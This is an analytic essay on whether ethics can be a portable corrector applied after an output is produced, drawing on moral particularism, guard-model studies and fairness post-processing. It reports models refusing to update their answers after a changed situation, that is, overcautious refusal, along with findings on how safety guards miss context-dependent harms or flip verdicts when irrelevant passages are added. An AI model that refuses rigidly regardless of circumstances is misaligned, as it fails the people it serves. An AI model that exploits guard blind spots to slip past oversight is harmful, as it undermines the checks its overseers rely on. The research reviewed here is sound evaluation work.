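# Whether ethics can be a separate correction applied to any output after the fact

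## What a portable ethical corrector would have to do

An ethical corrector is a separate step that takes a finished output, such as a letter, a decision or a planned action, and passes, blocks or rewrites it on ethical grounds. The producer is the person, program or AI model that made the output. Compliance officers and newspaper lawyers do this sort of work by hand, and software engineers now build correctors for AI systems. Someone might go further and work out the ethics once, build it into a single component, and attach that component to anything that writes, decides or acts. Such a corrector would be portable, meaning that people could use it unchanged across situations, subjects and producers. Whether a portable corrector is possible is partly an engineering question, but the answer also depends on a long dispute in moral philosophy over whether morality, or sound moral judgement,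 relies on principles.

### The proposal and its appeal

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a corrector of this kind for language models, the systems behind chatbots. They trained a small model on requests, each paired with an original answer and a corrected one, and called it a "plug-and-play" module. After training it once, they attached it to 11 language models, including some that they could use only through a company's interface and could not alter. They argued that a small module could correct a large model's answers because improving an existing answer is easier than writing one from scratch.

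The reasons for wanting such a corrector have changed little since. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, point out that training a model directly to behave well is expensive and can damage its other skills, and that requirements differ between communities and change over time. They leave the main model unchanged and add six small adapters, which are sets of extra weights that are each trained to repair one sort of harm. A router picks the adapter based on the draft. Operators can add or remove adapters with minor retraining of the router. One of the six is labelled "unethical_behavior" and listed alongside profanity and violence, as though ethics were one more subject that a specialist module could cover.

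Simpler checks are already common. A guard model is an AI model that classifies another system's inputs, outputs or actions as acceptable or not. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes these external classifiers as becoming a standard layer around deployed language models. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) adds a "conscience step" in which a language model reviews its own reasoning and outputs. Kolář then uses the reviews to retrain the model, so the check soon becomes part of the model it reviews.

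### The corrector as a function

Let *y* stand for the output, *x* for the request that prompted it, and *c* for the situation: who is asking, what people have agreed to, what is at stake, and any other fact that bears on the case. A corrector is then a function that returns *y′*, the version that finally goes out. If *y′* is the same as *y*, the corrector has passed the output. If *y′* is empty or a refusal, it has blocked it, and anything else is a rewrite. Correctors differ in what they receive:

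- *y′* = *f*(*y*): the corrector receives only the output. This is a context-blind corrector.
- *y′* = *f*(*x*, *y*): the corrector receives the request and the output.
- *y′* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *c*): the corrector receives the request, the output and facts about the situation. This is a context-reading corrector.

Ji and colleagues built the version that receives *x* and *y*. Because language models choose their words by probability, they wrote the whole system as a sum over possible drafts:

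π′(*y′* | *x*) = Σₖ μ(*y′* | *y*ₖ, *x*) · π(*y*ₖ | *x*)

Here π(*y*ₖ | *x*) is the probability that the producer answers request *x* with draft *y*ₖ, and μ(*y′* | *y*ₖ, *x*) is the probability that the corrector turns that draft into *y′*. Portability means that μ does not depend on the producer, so it stays the same when π is replaced with any other producer. μ does not depend on *c* either, except through what the request says about it.

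A corrector that sees the request as well as the response does not necessarily judge the response better. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, compared a leading guard's verdicts on responses with and without the request. Including a harmless request made little difference, but including a harmful one made the guard more likely to flag the response as harmful, whether or not it was. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, go further and write the best action itself as a function of context, *a\**(*c*).

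### One message in three situations

Suppose someone rings an office to ask where Maria is, and her assistant drafts this reply: "Maria is in hospital and will be away this month."

If the caller is a worried colleague, and Maria has asked the assistant to let the team know, the message is kind. If Maria told the assistant in confidence, and the caller is a manager deciding whom to lay off, the same message breaches her confidence and could lead to her losing her job. Suppose instead that Maria has asked for silence, but the caller is a doctor treating her flatmate for an unexplained collapse. Telling the doctor that Maria is in hospital too may save a life, because it suggests a common cause, perhaps a gas leak, and a third person is still asleep in the flat.

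The request and the output are identical in all three cases, so a corrector that receives only *x* and *y* has to treat them alike. Rewriting the output does not solve this, because cutting the word "hospital" would protect Maria from the manager but also keep the one fact that matters from the doctor.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) offers a theory for such cases, in which protecting privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its context. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) uses a version with five components: the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which sets the conditions for sharing. In one of its examples, a shop needs the home address of a customer who has bought something online. Giving the address to the delivery team is appropriate, but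 giving it to the marketing team is not, although the address and the purchase are the same. *Say Something Else* (2026) similarly observes that a personal detail may be suitable to share with a close friend, risky to tell a manager, and unnecessary in a housing transaction. Maria's message shows its subject and type of information, but not the recipient or the conditions for sharing, which distinguish the three cases.

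### Three kinds of portability

A corrector can be portable in three ways, and success in one is weak evidence of success in another. It is portable across situations if it gives the right result when the facts change but the topic does not, as when the doctor calls instead of the manager. It is portable across subject matters if a version that handles medical privacy well also handles loan refusals, war reporting and jokes at a funeral. It is portable across producers if it works equally well on drafts written by a receptionist, a form-letter program or a language model.

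A corrector's usefulness depends on whose drafts it corrects, because producers make different mistakes. This is true even though a corrector that receives only the text must treat the same sentence the same way whoever wrote it. Ji and colleagues ran one corrector on 11 producers, and it mostly helped, but by very different amounts. On one set of test questions, the middle-sized version improved harmlessness by 47.0% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, by 25.8% for GPT-4, and by only 2.4% for Llama2-70B-Chat, which already had safety training and so left little to correct. On another set, it made Claude 2's answers 69.4% more helpful and those of Llama2-70B-Chat 6.6% less helpful.

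The adapters that Campbell and colleagues built are less portable in this respect. Each consists of numbers added to the weights of one particular model, so a different model needs new adapters, though they can be made by the same method.

### Reasons, principles and two uses for a principle

Philosophers' vocabulary for moral verdicts helps specify what a corrector would have to get right. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an act. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) gives the example of a man choosing between two apartments, who lists the pros and cons of each, judges how heavily each item weighs, and then sees where the balance lies. Each item is a contributory reason, which means it counts without settling the matter. Its valence is whether it counts for or against. The message would relieve a colleague's worry, which is a reason to send it, but Maria spoke in confidence,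 which is a reason not to.

Berker sets out three levels in this picture. The lowest level consists of facts stated without moral vocabulary, such as who rang and what Maria said. These facts give rise to reasons, each with a valence (for or against the act) and a weight, and the reasons together determine whether the act is right or wrong. A corrector can therefore fail by missing a fact, misjudging the reason a fact gives, or combining sound reasons badly.

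A moral principle is a general claim about such matters, and it can be read as absolute or contributory. As an absolute principle, "do not reveal a confidence" means that revealing one is always wrong, whatever the reasons for doing it. As a contributory principle, it means that revealing a confidence always counts against an act, though the act may still be right on balance. Jonathan Dancy draws this distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* and notes that absolute principles cannot conflict. If one forbids every breach of confidence and another requires every life-saving warning, the doctor's call shows that at least one is false. Contributory principles can both apply to the call, but they leave open which outweighs the other.

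A moral principle can also serve as a standard, which explains why acts are right or wrong, or as a guide, which people use to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) compares this to investing in the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success but is useless as advice. Good advice would be "have a diversified portfolio," which doesn't explain what success is. Many utilitarians, who hold that right acts are those that produce the most happiness, treat that principle as a standard and recommend everyday rules such as truth-telling as guides.

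A corrector needs a guide, which could in principle work well without being the deepest truth about ethics. Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, counts a guide as valuable if conscientious people act well more reliably with it than without it. By that test, a valuable guide may sometimes err and may require judgement to apply. Väyrynen borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which asks whether a rule against vehicles in the park covers a statue of a Jeep that serves as a war memorial. A park-keeper can settle that on the spot, but an automatic corrector would have to supply any judgement its rules require.

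### Generalism and particularism

Generalism is the family of views on which morality, or sound moral judgement, depends on principles. Particularism is the family of views that deny this. Some particularists hold that there are no true moral principles, others that we have no good evidence of any. A more cautious group, whose best-known member is Dancy, allows that some principles may be true but denies that moral thought needs them. Particularists can accept rules of thumb. Dancy thinks principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need, and that they can lead their user into error.

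W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, that always count in a decision, and held that no general rule settles how to weigh them against each other. R. M. Hare held that moral judgements must be universalizable, meaning that anyone who judges one case must make the same judgement about any case like it in the relevant respects, and he used this requirement to argue for a form of consequentialism. John McDowell held that a good person knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way", without applying universal principles. Dancy rejects even Ross's claim that certain features always count the same way, arguing that a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another.

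If there are true moral principles that people can state, a builder who finds them can expect a corrector based on them to work in new cases. Particularists expect rules drawn from past cases to fail in some new ones, and they expect the past cases to give little warning about which ones.

### Why some function must exist

Both families can agree that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. Philosophers call this the supervenience of the moral on the non-moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second act that was otherwise exactly the same, including the sum, the method, the clients' trust, the use of the money and all the consequences, would also have to be wrong. Karen Bennett, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains the general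 idea in terms of copying, where duplicating the underlying states also duplicates whatever supervenes on them.

Let *s* be a complete situation, consisting of *x*, *y* and a *c* that leaves nothing out. Each *s* is assigned the verdict that is correct for a case fitting that description. This assignment would fail only if two cases fitted the same complete description but deserved different verdicts, and supervenience rules that out. So, provided that some acts really are right and others wrong, there is a function *V*(*s*) from complete situations to correct verdicts. This holds even if considerations combine differently in different situations. Berker makes this point about the step from reasons to verdicts with an example from arithmetic. The rule "add the two numbers if both are even, otherwise multiply them" sounds like two procedures but is a single function.

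Supervenience guarantees a single verdict only when the description of an act is complete. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges it right, then learns that many more people died as a result and judges it wrong again.

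The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* records that some philosophers have used supervenience to argue against particularism. They reason that if every complete description of an act fixes a verdict, then "any act exactly like this one is wrong" is a true principle without exceptions. Particularists accept the generalization but don't consider it a principle. Väyrynen observes that a complete description of a right act includes facts irrelevant to its rightness, such as that it took place east of Hollywood. The description may also be too complex for any human to think. Most generalists agree that a genuine principle has to identify the features that explain the verdict.

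Strandberg goes further in *Particularism and Supervenience*, arguing that we can trim the description to a set of features, none of them superfluous, and that anything with those features must have the same moral status. That looks much more like a principle, and Strandberg accepts that it conflicts with the view that there are no moral principles. But he allows that many different sets might make acts wrong, and his argument doesn't show that the list of them is finite, so even if he is right, someone building a corrector would still not have a specification.

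Supervenience therefore settles that there is something for a corrector to compute, and leaves four questions open:

1. Can a corrector compute the function from what it receives? *V* takes complete situations, and a real corrector gets a message, perhaps a request, and at most a selection of the surrounding facts.
2. Can anyone write the function down? It might need infinitely many clauses, or clauses that only a person with moral judgement can apply.
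3. Can a person or a machine learn it from cases? A builder who cannot state the rule for Maria's message might still train a corrector on thousands of examples, but examples help with new cases only if the pattern in them carries on.
4. Can the corrector run separately from the producer? Whoever drafts the reply about Maria may already have had to judge who is asking and why, and a corrector that repeats that judgement may need most of what the producer knows.

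## What the corrector is shown: the output, the situation and the other outputs

### The least error a context-blind corrector can make

Every fully described situation may have a correct verdict, but a corrector that receives only the output cannot tell which situation it came from. The resulting error can be calculated without settling any dispute in ethics.

Take one output, and let *p* be the share of the situations producing it in which sending it would be wrong. A context-blind corrector has to follow the same policy in all of them. If it passes the output, it errs in a share *p* of cases. If it blocks the output, it errs in the other 1 − *p*. Acting at random does not help, because a corrector that blocks with probability *q* has an error rate of

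(1 − *q*) · *p* + *q* · (1 − *p*),

and this never falls below the smaller of the two. A context-blind corrector that can only pass or block therefore errs at least min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of the time.

Suppose Maria's assistant drafts "Maria is in hospital and will be away this month" in 100 situations, and sending it would be wrong in 10 of them. A corrector that always passes the message makes 10 errors. One that always blocks it makes 90, which may include keeping the message from her doctor. One that blocks at random one time in ten makes 18 errors on average, letting through 9 harmful messages and blocking 9 good ones. If the corrector sees only the message, training can't bring the number of errors below 10.

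Some errors matter more than others. If a wrongful disclosure is ten times as bad as a wrongful silence, passing the output does 10 × 10 = 100 units of harm and blocking it does 90, so blocking becomes the better policy even though the corrector is still wrong in 90 situations.

A corrector that can rewrite outputs can make fewer errors than one that can't. If the doctor accounts for 1 call in 100 and nobody else needs the mention of the hospital, cutting it leaves one error instead of ten, though someone may die because of that error. A rewriting corrector's lowest possible error rate is the share of situations in which even the best single wording is wrong.

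Over all the outputs a producer makes, the floor for passing and blocking is an average:

Σ Pr(*y*) · min(*p*ᵧ, 1 − *p*ᵧ),

where Pr(*y*) is how often output *y* occurs and *p*ᵧ is the share of its occurrences that are wrong. Imagine an office that sends 900 routine messages, 1% of them wrongly, and 100 messages about people's health, 40% of them wrongly. If a corrector cannot tell the good messages of each sort from the bad, it makes at least 9 + 40 = 49 errors, and a tenth of the messages account for most of them. Context-blind checks can do well where *p* is close to 0 or 1. A filter that stops customers' full card numbers from leaving a bank by email will seldom stop anything that should have gone.

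Extra facts reduce the minimum number of errors the corrector can make only if they would change a decision. Suppose the corrector also learns whether the caller belongs to Maria's team. If team members account for 85 of the 100 situations and for 1 of the 10 in which passing the message is wrong, the corrector can pass it to them and block it for the other 15 callers, 9 of whom should not hear it. It then makes 7 errors, because it passes the message to 1 team member who should not hear it and blocks it for 6 outsiders who should. If outsiders had accounted for only 6 of the 10 wrong cases, passing the message to them would still have been better than blocking it, and the corrector would have made 10 errors as before.

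The argument relies on one moral premise, that the same words can be right to send in one situation and wrong in another. A consequentialist accepts this because the words have different effects on a colleague and on a manager planning layoffs. A Kantian can accept it because people can say the same words while acting on different principles. In Kant's example, a man wrongly promises to repay a loan when he knows he cannot, but an honest borrower can make the same promise in the same words. Particularists accept the premise readily, but it does not depend on holism about reasons, since Maria's callers differ in which considerations are present at all.

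For an output that is always wrong, *p* is 1 and the floor is zero. But even if certain acts are wrong everywhere, most absolute prohibitions concern acts that a text does not reveal. A total ban on lying, for example, applies to "Maria is on holiday" only if the writer believes that she isn't.

A careful producer can also lower the floor on the corrector's errors by describing the situation in the output. If the assistant adds "she asked me to let the team know" whenever that is true, and only then, the corrector can tell the two kinds of message apart. But this works only because the assistant has already identified the right question, whether she asked for the team to be told, and answered it honestly.

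### Showing the corrector the situation

Choi and Kwon tested whether guards miss harms that can be recognized only from the situation, and whether language models act on facts about the situation when they have them.

For the guards, they wrote 24 scenarios by hand about AI agents that run computer systems, manage data, move money or control machinery. In one, a background process is writing heavily to a company's file server. This fits a nightly archiving job due at that hour, so the right response is to log it and wait for a human. Then a monitor shows the process overwriting files with scrambled data and adding ".locked" to their names, more than 4,000 of them in 90 seconds. This is ransomware, and the agent should now stop the process at once, because waiting would let the attack finish.

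Choi and Kwon gave the cautious action, now harmful, to four guards. Three received only the action. These were a filter for dangerous commands, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4, and a language model applying a fixed company policy. The fourth was the same language model, but it also received a description of the situation. As checks, they ran the guards on the 24 correct interventions and on 6 openly destructive actions, such as deleting an entire disk.

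| Guard | Shown | Harmful caution caught | Correct interventions wrongly flagged | Destructive actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command filter | action | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | action | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 3 of 6 |
| Model with fixed policy | action | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
| Model with the situation | action and situation | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 6 of 6 |

The guards that weren't shown the situation missed a robot arm swinging towards a worker and an unauthorised payment of $2.4 million. A better guard of the same kind would still have faced the error floor, because each cautious action is right in the ordinary version of its scenario and wrong in the changed one. If the two versions are equally common, *p* is one half, and no guard that sees only the action can be right more than half the time. A guard could catch all 24 harmful cases by blocking every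 decision to wait, but it would also block the 24 correct decisions. Replacing the filter with a language model only added false alarms.

The fourth guard's perfect score should be read with more caution. Choi and Kwon call it an upper bound, because the guard received the same cues as the agent. Another language model in the same role also caught all 24, though it wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct interventions. The test for false alarms used only interventions, so it does not show whether the fourth guard would have left the cautious action alone in the ordinary versions. All 24 scenarios flip in the same direction, from caution being right to caution being harmful. Choi and Kwon also chose cases with clear consequences, on which people who judge by results and people who judge by rules would agree, so these cases are easier than those of Maria's three callers.

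The agents rarely made these mistakes. When Choi and Kwon gave six language models a choice between intervening and waiting in the changed scenarios, the highest average rate of wrongly waiting was 4.7%. A guard's inability to catch an error matters little if the agent seldom makes it, so the result of 0 out of 24 measures what such guards can detect, not how often they would fail in use.

Knowing the situation does not guarantee acting on it. In a larger experiment, Choi and Kwon took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from a safety benchmark called PacifAIst. In each, an AI must weigh its own survival against human safety, divide a scarce resource, or decide whether to evade oversight to reach its goal. The researchers gave each dilemma a short "situational update" that made a different answer correct, without changing the question or the choices. They did the same with 200 questions about everyday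 and social common sense. Two people checked a sample of 88 safety updates, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements. They found that 94.3% of the sampled updates changed the correct answer.

They then measured how often a model that had answered correctly before the update kept its old answer afterwards. Over 12 models, the average was 32.4% for the safety dilemmas and 15.1% for the commonsense questions. All 12 did worse on safety, though the gap for Qwen3-32B was under a percentage point. The dilemmas about scarce resources had the highest accuracy before the update, at 93.8%, yet also the highest rate of keeping the old answer after it, at 37.5%.

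Most of the models had understood the change. Choi and Kwon collected 121 written answers in which 11 models stuck to the old action. Ten of the models mentioned the update every time, while the small Llama-3.1-8B often refused without engaging with the question. In 76% of the failures, the model said it would not take that kind of action whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of its failures, compared with 3% for nine other models. It called one update "a manipulation pattern I should name explicitly".

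This suspicion is sometimes justified. A person who wants a harmful action approved can write a false update, and a corrector that treats every update as true is easy to fool. Choi and Kwon acknowledge that making models more responsive to context may make them easier to manipulate, but they did not measure this. They also grant that a defender of firm rules could call some of these refusals principled. In the agent scenarios, they avoided the problem of trust by using readings from sensors and monitors instead of reports from people. In an office, much of the information a corrector needs about Maria comes from people, including the caller, who may have a reason to lie.

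### Facts that should make no difference

An ideal corrector can ignore irrelevant facts, so giving it more facts never raises its error floor. Real guards are less able to ignore irrelevant facts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied guards in systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents related to a request and adds them to it before the language model answers. The added documents were harmless Wikipedia passages on the same topic as the request. They did not change whether the request was harmful, so a guard's verdict should have stayed the same.

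The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests and had eight language models answer them. They then ran five guards on the requests, and on the requests together with the answers, with and without five added passages. They call the share of verdicts that changed the flip rate:

flip rate = (cases in which the two verdicts differ) / (all cases).

When the guards judged requests, the flip rate averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24% across guards. When they judged answers, it averaged 8.4% and ranged from 5% to 15%. Of the flips on requests, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, as did 64% of the 150 flips on answers that the researchers checked by hand.

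A single passage caused much of this, and adding more made only a modest difference. Random passages unrelated to the request also caused flips, fewer for most guards but more for some, so distraction by related material is only part of the explanation. Asking the guards to reason for longer, or warning them in their instructions about the added text, helped only slightly. A guard's steadiness could also depend on what it was judging. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest of the five at judging requests and the least steady at judging answers.

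Similar failures occur when only the format of a case changes. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out that an attempt to leak protected data may appear as a direct request, as a command deep in an AI agent's activity log, or as a message between two agents. Guards trained on one of these formats often fail on the others. A guard built for agents' logs did very well on them but worse on cases that came with a written policy, while a guard built for written policies failed on the logs.

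Better training can remove much of this weakness. Pham and colleagues presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats: as a request, a response, a conversation, one agent's log and the log of a group of agents. They trained a small guard to classify every version and to represent versions of the same case similarly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that were correct, rose by an average of 45 points out of 100 on three tests with unfamiliar formats, but barely changed on ordinary requests and responses. The large gain partly reflects how badly the original guard had done, but it is evidence that guards can learn to disregard presentation.

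Steadiness alone is a poor goal, however. A guard that checked only the output would have a flip rate of zero under added documents, but it would also miss all 24 of Choi and Kwon's harmful cases. A good context-reading corrector has to change its verdict when a monitor reports locked files and keep it when someone pastes in an encyclopedia article, so it has to distinguish the facts that matter from those that don't. Pham and colleagues could decide this in advance because they made the different versions themselves and knew that each set described the same case. In a new situation, deciding whether a fact matters is part of the moral judgement the corrector is there to make.

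### Wrongs that appear only across many outputs

Sometimes neither the output nor the facts about one person reveal what is wrong. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that firing someone because of race or gender is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is the same. The dismissal letter probably won't mention the real reason. The evidence may be in the employer's other decisions, for example if it kept white workers with the same record. Similarly, a bank's refusal of one loan can look reasonable until someone compares it with how the bank treated other applicants.

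A corrector for wrongs of this kind needs information about the producer's other outputs. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes one such corrector, which adjusts the answers of any system that makes yes-or-no predictions after the system has produced them, without retraining it or knowing how it works.

They first had to say what a fair pattern is. One candidate, demographic parity, requires the system to say yes equally often in each group. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could meet this standard by lending to reliable applicants in one group and careless ones in another, as long as the percentages matched. If the groups differ in how often people repay, the standard also forbids perfect predictions. They propose equalized odds instead. Let *D* be the system's decision, with 1 for yes, *T* what actually happens, with 1 for repayment,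 and *G* the person's group. Equalized odds requires that

Pr(*D* = 1 | *T* = *t*, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *T* = *t*, *G* = B), for *t* = 0 and *t* = 1.

Each group must have the same true positive rate (the chance of a yes among people who would repay) and the same false positive rate (the chance of a yes among people who would default). Perfect predictions always pass this test.

The corrector receives only the decision and the person's group. Four probabilities determine its behaviour, one for each combination of decision and group. Each is the chance that the final answer is yes. To choose them, the builder needs past data on decisions, groups and outcomes. Hiding group membership from the system would not be a substitute for this correction, because other facts, such as where someone lives, often reveal a person's group.

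Suppose a lender's system has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in group A, and rates of 0.6 and 0.2 in group B. People in group B who would repay are less likely to get a loan than equally reliable people in group A. Leave B's decisions alone. In group A, keep each yes with probability *k* and turn each no into a yes with probability *m*. Matching B's rates requires

0.8*k* + 0.2*m* = 0.6 (people who would repay)

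0.2*k* + 0.8*m* = 0.2 (people who would default)

The solution is *k* ≈ 0.733 and *m* ≈ 0.067. Among 1,000 people in group A who would repay, the system originally approved 800. The corrector keeps 587 of those approvals and adds 13 from those the system had turned down, for a total of 600. Among 1,000 who would default, it keeps 147 of the 200 approvals and adds 53, so 200 defaulters still get loans, though not all the same people. The two groups now have equal odds. No one in group B is better off, and 200 fewer reliable borrowers in group A get loans.

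The builder could instead try to raise group B's true positive rate. Turning half of B's refusals into approvals lifts it to 0.8, but also raises B's false positive rate to 0.6, and equalized odds requires the same false positive rate in group A. A corrector that is given only the decision and the group cannot distinguish B's mistaken refusals from its correct ones. If as many people repay as default, and both kinds of error are equally bad, making A's predictions worse is the best equalized-odds correction available. Hardt and colleagues observe that the group with the worst predictions limits the result for everyone. They count this as an advantage because it gives the lender a reason to collect better information about that group.

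Many systems produce a score before a decision, and a corrector that sees the score can do better than one that sees only the decision. It can set a different cut-off for each group and decide at random only where cut-offs alone cannot equalise both rates. Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the scores are as accurate as the data allow, adjusting them afterwards gives the best predictions possible under equalized odds. Slightly less accurate scores give only slightly worse predictions.

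*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared more than 11,000 trained models on 11 prediction tasks. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model afterwards could achieve any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. This is strong evidence in favour of separate correctors. Once people have agreed on the groups, the outcome to predict and the definition of fairness, they can correct for fairness in a later step without changing the producer.

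### Two causes behind the same statistics

The corrector also lacks some relevant information, as Hardt and colleagues show with two imaginary cases. In one, a person's chance of repaying is statistically linked to their group. The lender has a direct measure of reliability, such as financial activity, and a fact that only indicates the group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. The most accurate score uses both, so it gives some applicants extra points because of their ancestry. Equalized odds seems fair here because it removes those points and keeps the measure of reliability.

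In the other case, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is wealth itself, but it fails the equalized-odds test. The corrector fixes this by subtracting points from the wealthier group and adding them to the poorer one. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination". Some people would welcome it, especially if past injustice caused the difference in wealth. Others would object that it bases scores partly on group membership, which the lender had never considered.

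Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the groups, outcomes, original scores and corrected scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, which means no test that uses only this information can tell the cases apart. The correction subtracts 1 from the score of everyone in the favoured group, A, and adds 1 to the score of everyone in the other group, B. An applicant from A with a score of 1.5 and an applicant from B with a score of −0.5 both end up with 0.5, although under the model's formula their chances of repaying are about 95% and 27%. In the ancestry case, the correction removes a bonus for ancestry, but in the wealth case it gives a rich applicant and a poor one the same score even though wealth affects repayment.

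Giving the corrector the columns of data behind the scores would not be enough either. The two cases can share one dataset, in which wealth equals the ancestry indicator plus the measure of reliability, so telling them apart requires knowing what the columns mean or what causes what. Maria's corrector failed because it lacked information it could have been given, namely who was calling. A fairness corrector can have complete statistics on every applicant and still lack the fact the moral verdict depends on.

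### Taking a fairness correction somewhere new

Selbst and colleagues use "portability trap" to mean the mistake of assuming that a technical solution designed for one social setting will work in another. They trace it to habits that serve programmers well elsewhere. Programmers value reusable code, and machine learning groups problems by their form, so the same method can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. Selbst and colleagues also mention a well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper" for any classifier, which is close to a small-scale version of the portable corrector.

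Selbst and colleagues argue against such wrappers because every fairness method depends on assumptions about the world, for example that the data are close to the facts that matter, or that the groups are broadly alike with respect to the task. These assumptions hold in some places and fail in others. How people respond to the output also matters. A tool that rates defendants' risk may guarantee a limited racial disparity if judges follow its recommendations, but judges follow them only some of the time, and perhaps less often for some defendants than for others. A designer can model how the judges of one court behave and choose assumptions that are true there, but the resulting tool is specific to that court. Selbst and colleagues think that even two court jurisdictions may differ too much for a system to transfer well.

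They offer this as a conceptual argument and report no experiments, and later work has shown that some corrections do carry over. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a system that moves to a time or place where the outcome has become more common in one group than in another. They assume that nothing else changes, so people in a given group who repay look the same in the data as they did before, and so do people who default. Under that assumption, they prove that a system that satisfies equalized odds continues to satisfy it exactly. Demographic parity generally breaks, because the share of a group that receives a yes depends on how many of its members repay:

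share approved = *r* · (true positive rate) + (1 − *r*) · (false positive rate),

where *r* is the share who repay. Take the corrected lender, whose rates are now 0.6 and 0.2 in both groups. If half of each group repays, the lender approves 40% of each. If repayment in group B falls to 30%, the lender approves 32% of B and still 40% of A. The odds are still equal, but the approval rates are not. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a system with any predictive power cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change unless the shifts in the two groups happen to offset each other. They also supply a method for restoring parity, which needs new data from the new setting, though not the outcomes.

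*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) gives another example of successful transfer. It tests a rule for deciding when evidence of a gap between groups is strong enough to act on. The paper sets the rule once and applies it unchanged to five statistical environments, with changes such as rarer outcomes or noisier predictions. In four of them, the rule's losses stayed within 2% of those of a rule tailored to that environment. It failed in the fifth, where bias was extremely rare, because evidence built up too slowly and the rule took too long to reach a decision.

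Both results concern changes in numbers. Selbst and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply and objected that methods for transferring models between settings represent context only as a shift in the joint distribution of features and labels. When a lender moves from salaried city workers to farmers, an irregular income may stop being a sign of unreliability, in which case the assumption behind Asiaee and Aryan's proof no longer holds. A decision can also come to mean something different to the person who receives it, and a distribution does not record that.

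Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested whether a widely used correction, which sets separate cut-offs for each group, works across different subjects. The eight evaluations included criminal justice, lending, health care and education, and the main test was demographic parity. The correction narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 pairings of a prediction model with a subject where the gap was originally above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 pairings where it was originally below 5 points.

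Some of the failures came from how Narla measured the gap. Four of the five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, and the fifth disappeared when the cut-offs came from data the model had not seen. The correction therefore transfers better on large gaps than it appeared to from the first count, though 5 of the 14 pairings used the same law school data. The evidence that it harms nearly fair systems comes from only four pairings, all from lending, and the harm was small. In the clearest case, the gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points.

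A less visible failure occurred in consumer lending. One model had flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The corrector brought this ratio to almost exactly 1, but did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group. The model had originally flagged under 4% of borrowers overall, and about 20% actually defaulted. Part of the rise may come from a change in how the software chose its cut-offs, which Narla did not separate from the effect of the fairness constraint. A lender who looked only at the ratio would have recorded a success and missed the increase in predicted defaults among both poor and rich borrowers.

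In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied predictions of which students will finish their college courses. A favourable prediction has a different meaning here, because advisers contact the students predicted to be at risk. Colleges buy the prediction software and usually cannot inspect or change it, so correcting its output is one of their few options. The researchers tested six such corrections on their own prediction model, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, and treated the model as though a vendor controlled it.

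A positive prediction benefits a borrower, but a struggling student who is predicted to succeed won't hear from an adviser. One correction made the college flag about half of all students, when its advisers could handle between 8% and 25%. Two others needed to know which group was disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions assumed it was the smaller one. International students were the smaller group at this college, but the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students, and both corrections widened the difference. Under one of them, the share of struggling international students wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, so even fewer would have heard from an adviser.

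The study covers one college, and the mistake about group size was in the researchers' implementation, so other versions might avoid it. McConvey and colleagues reran one of the two corrections, this time identifying the disadvantaged group from the actual difference in predictions. The gap between domestic and international students narrowed, although some of the errors moved to other students. The method for changing predictions worked as designed in both runs, but the first time it lacked the information about which group was disadvantaged at this college.

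## Whether a consideration always counts the same way

Suppose the corrector now receives the whole situation, including who is asking about Maria, what she has agreed to, and what each caller will do with the answer. It still has to reach a verdict from these facts, and the simplest method is a table of weights. Someone decides once how much each kind of fact counts for or against an output, and the corrector adds up the weights of the facts that apply. If the same weights are right in every situation, the corrector can work wherever it can recognize the facts.

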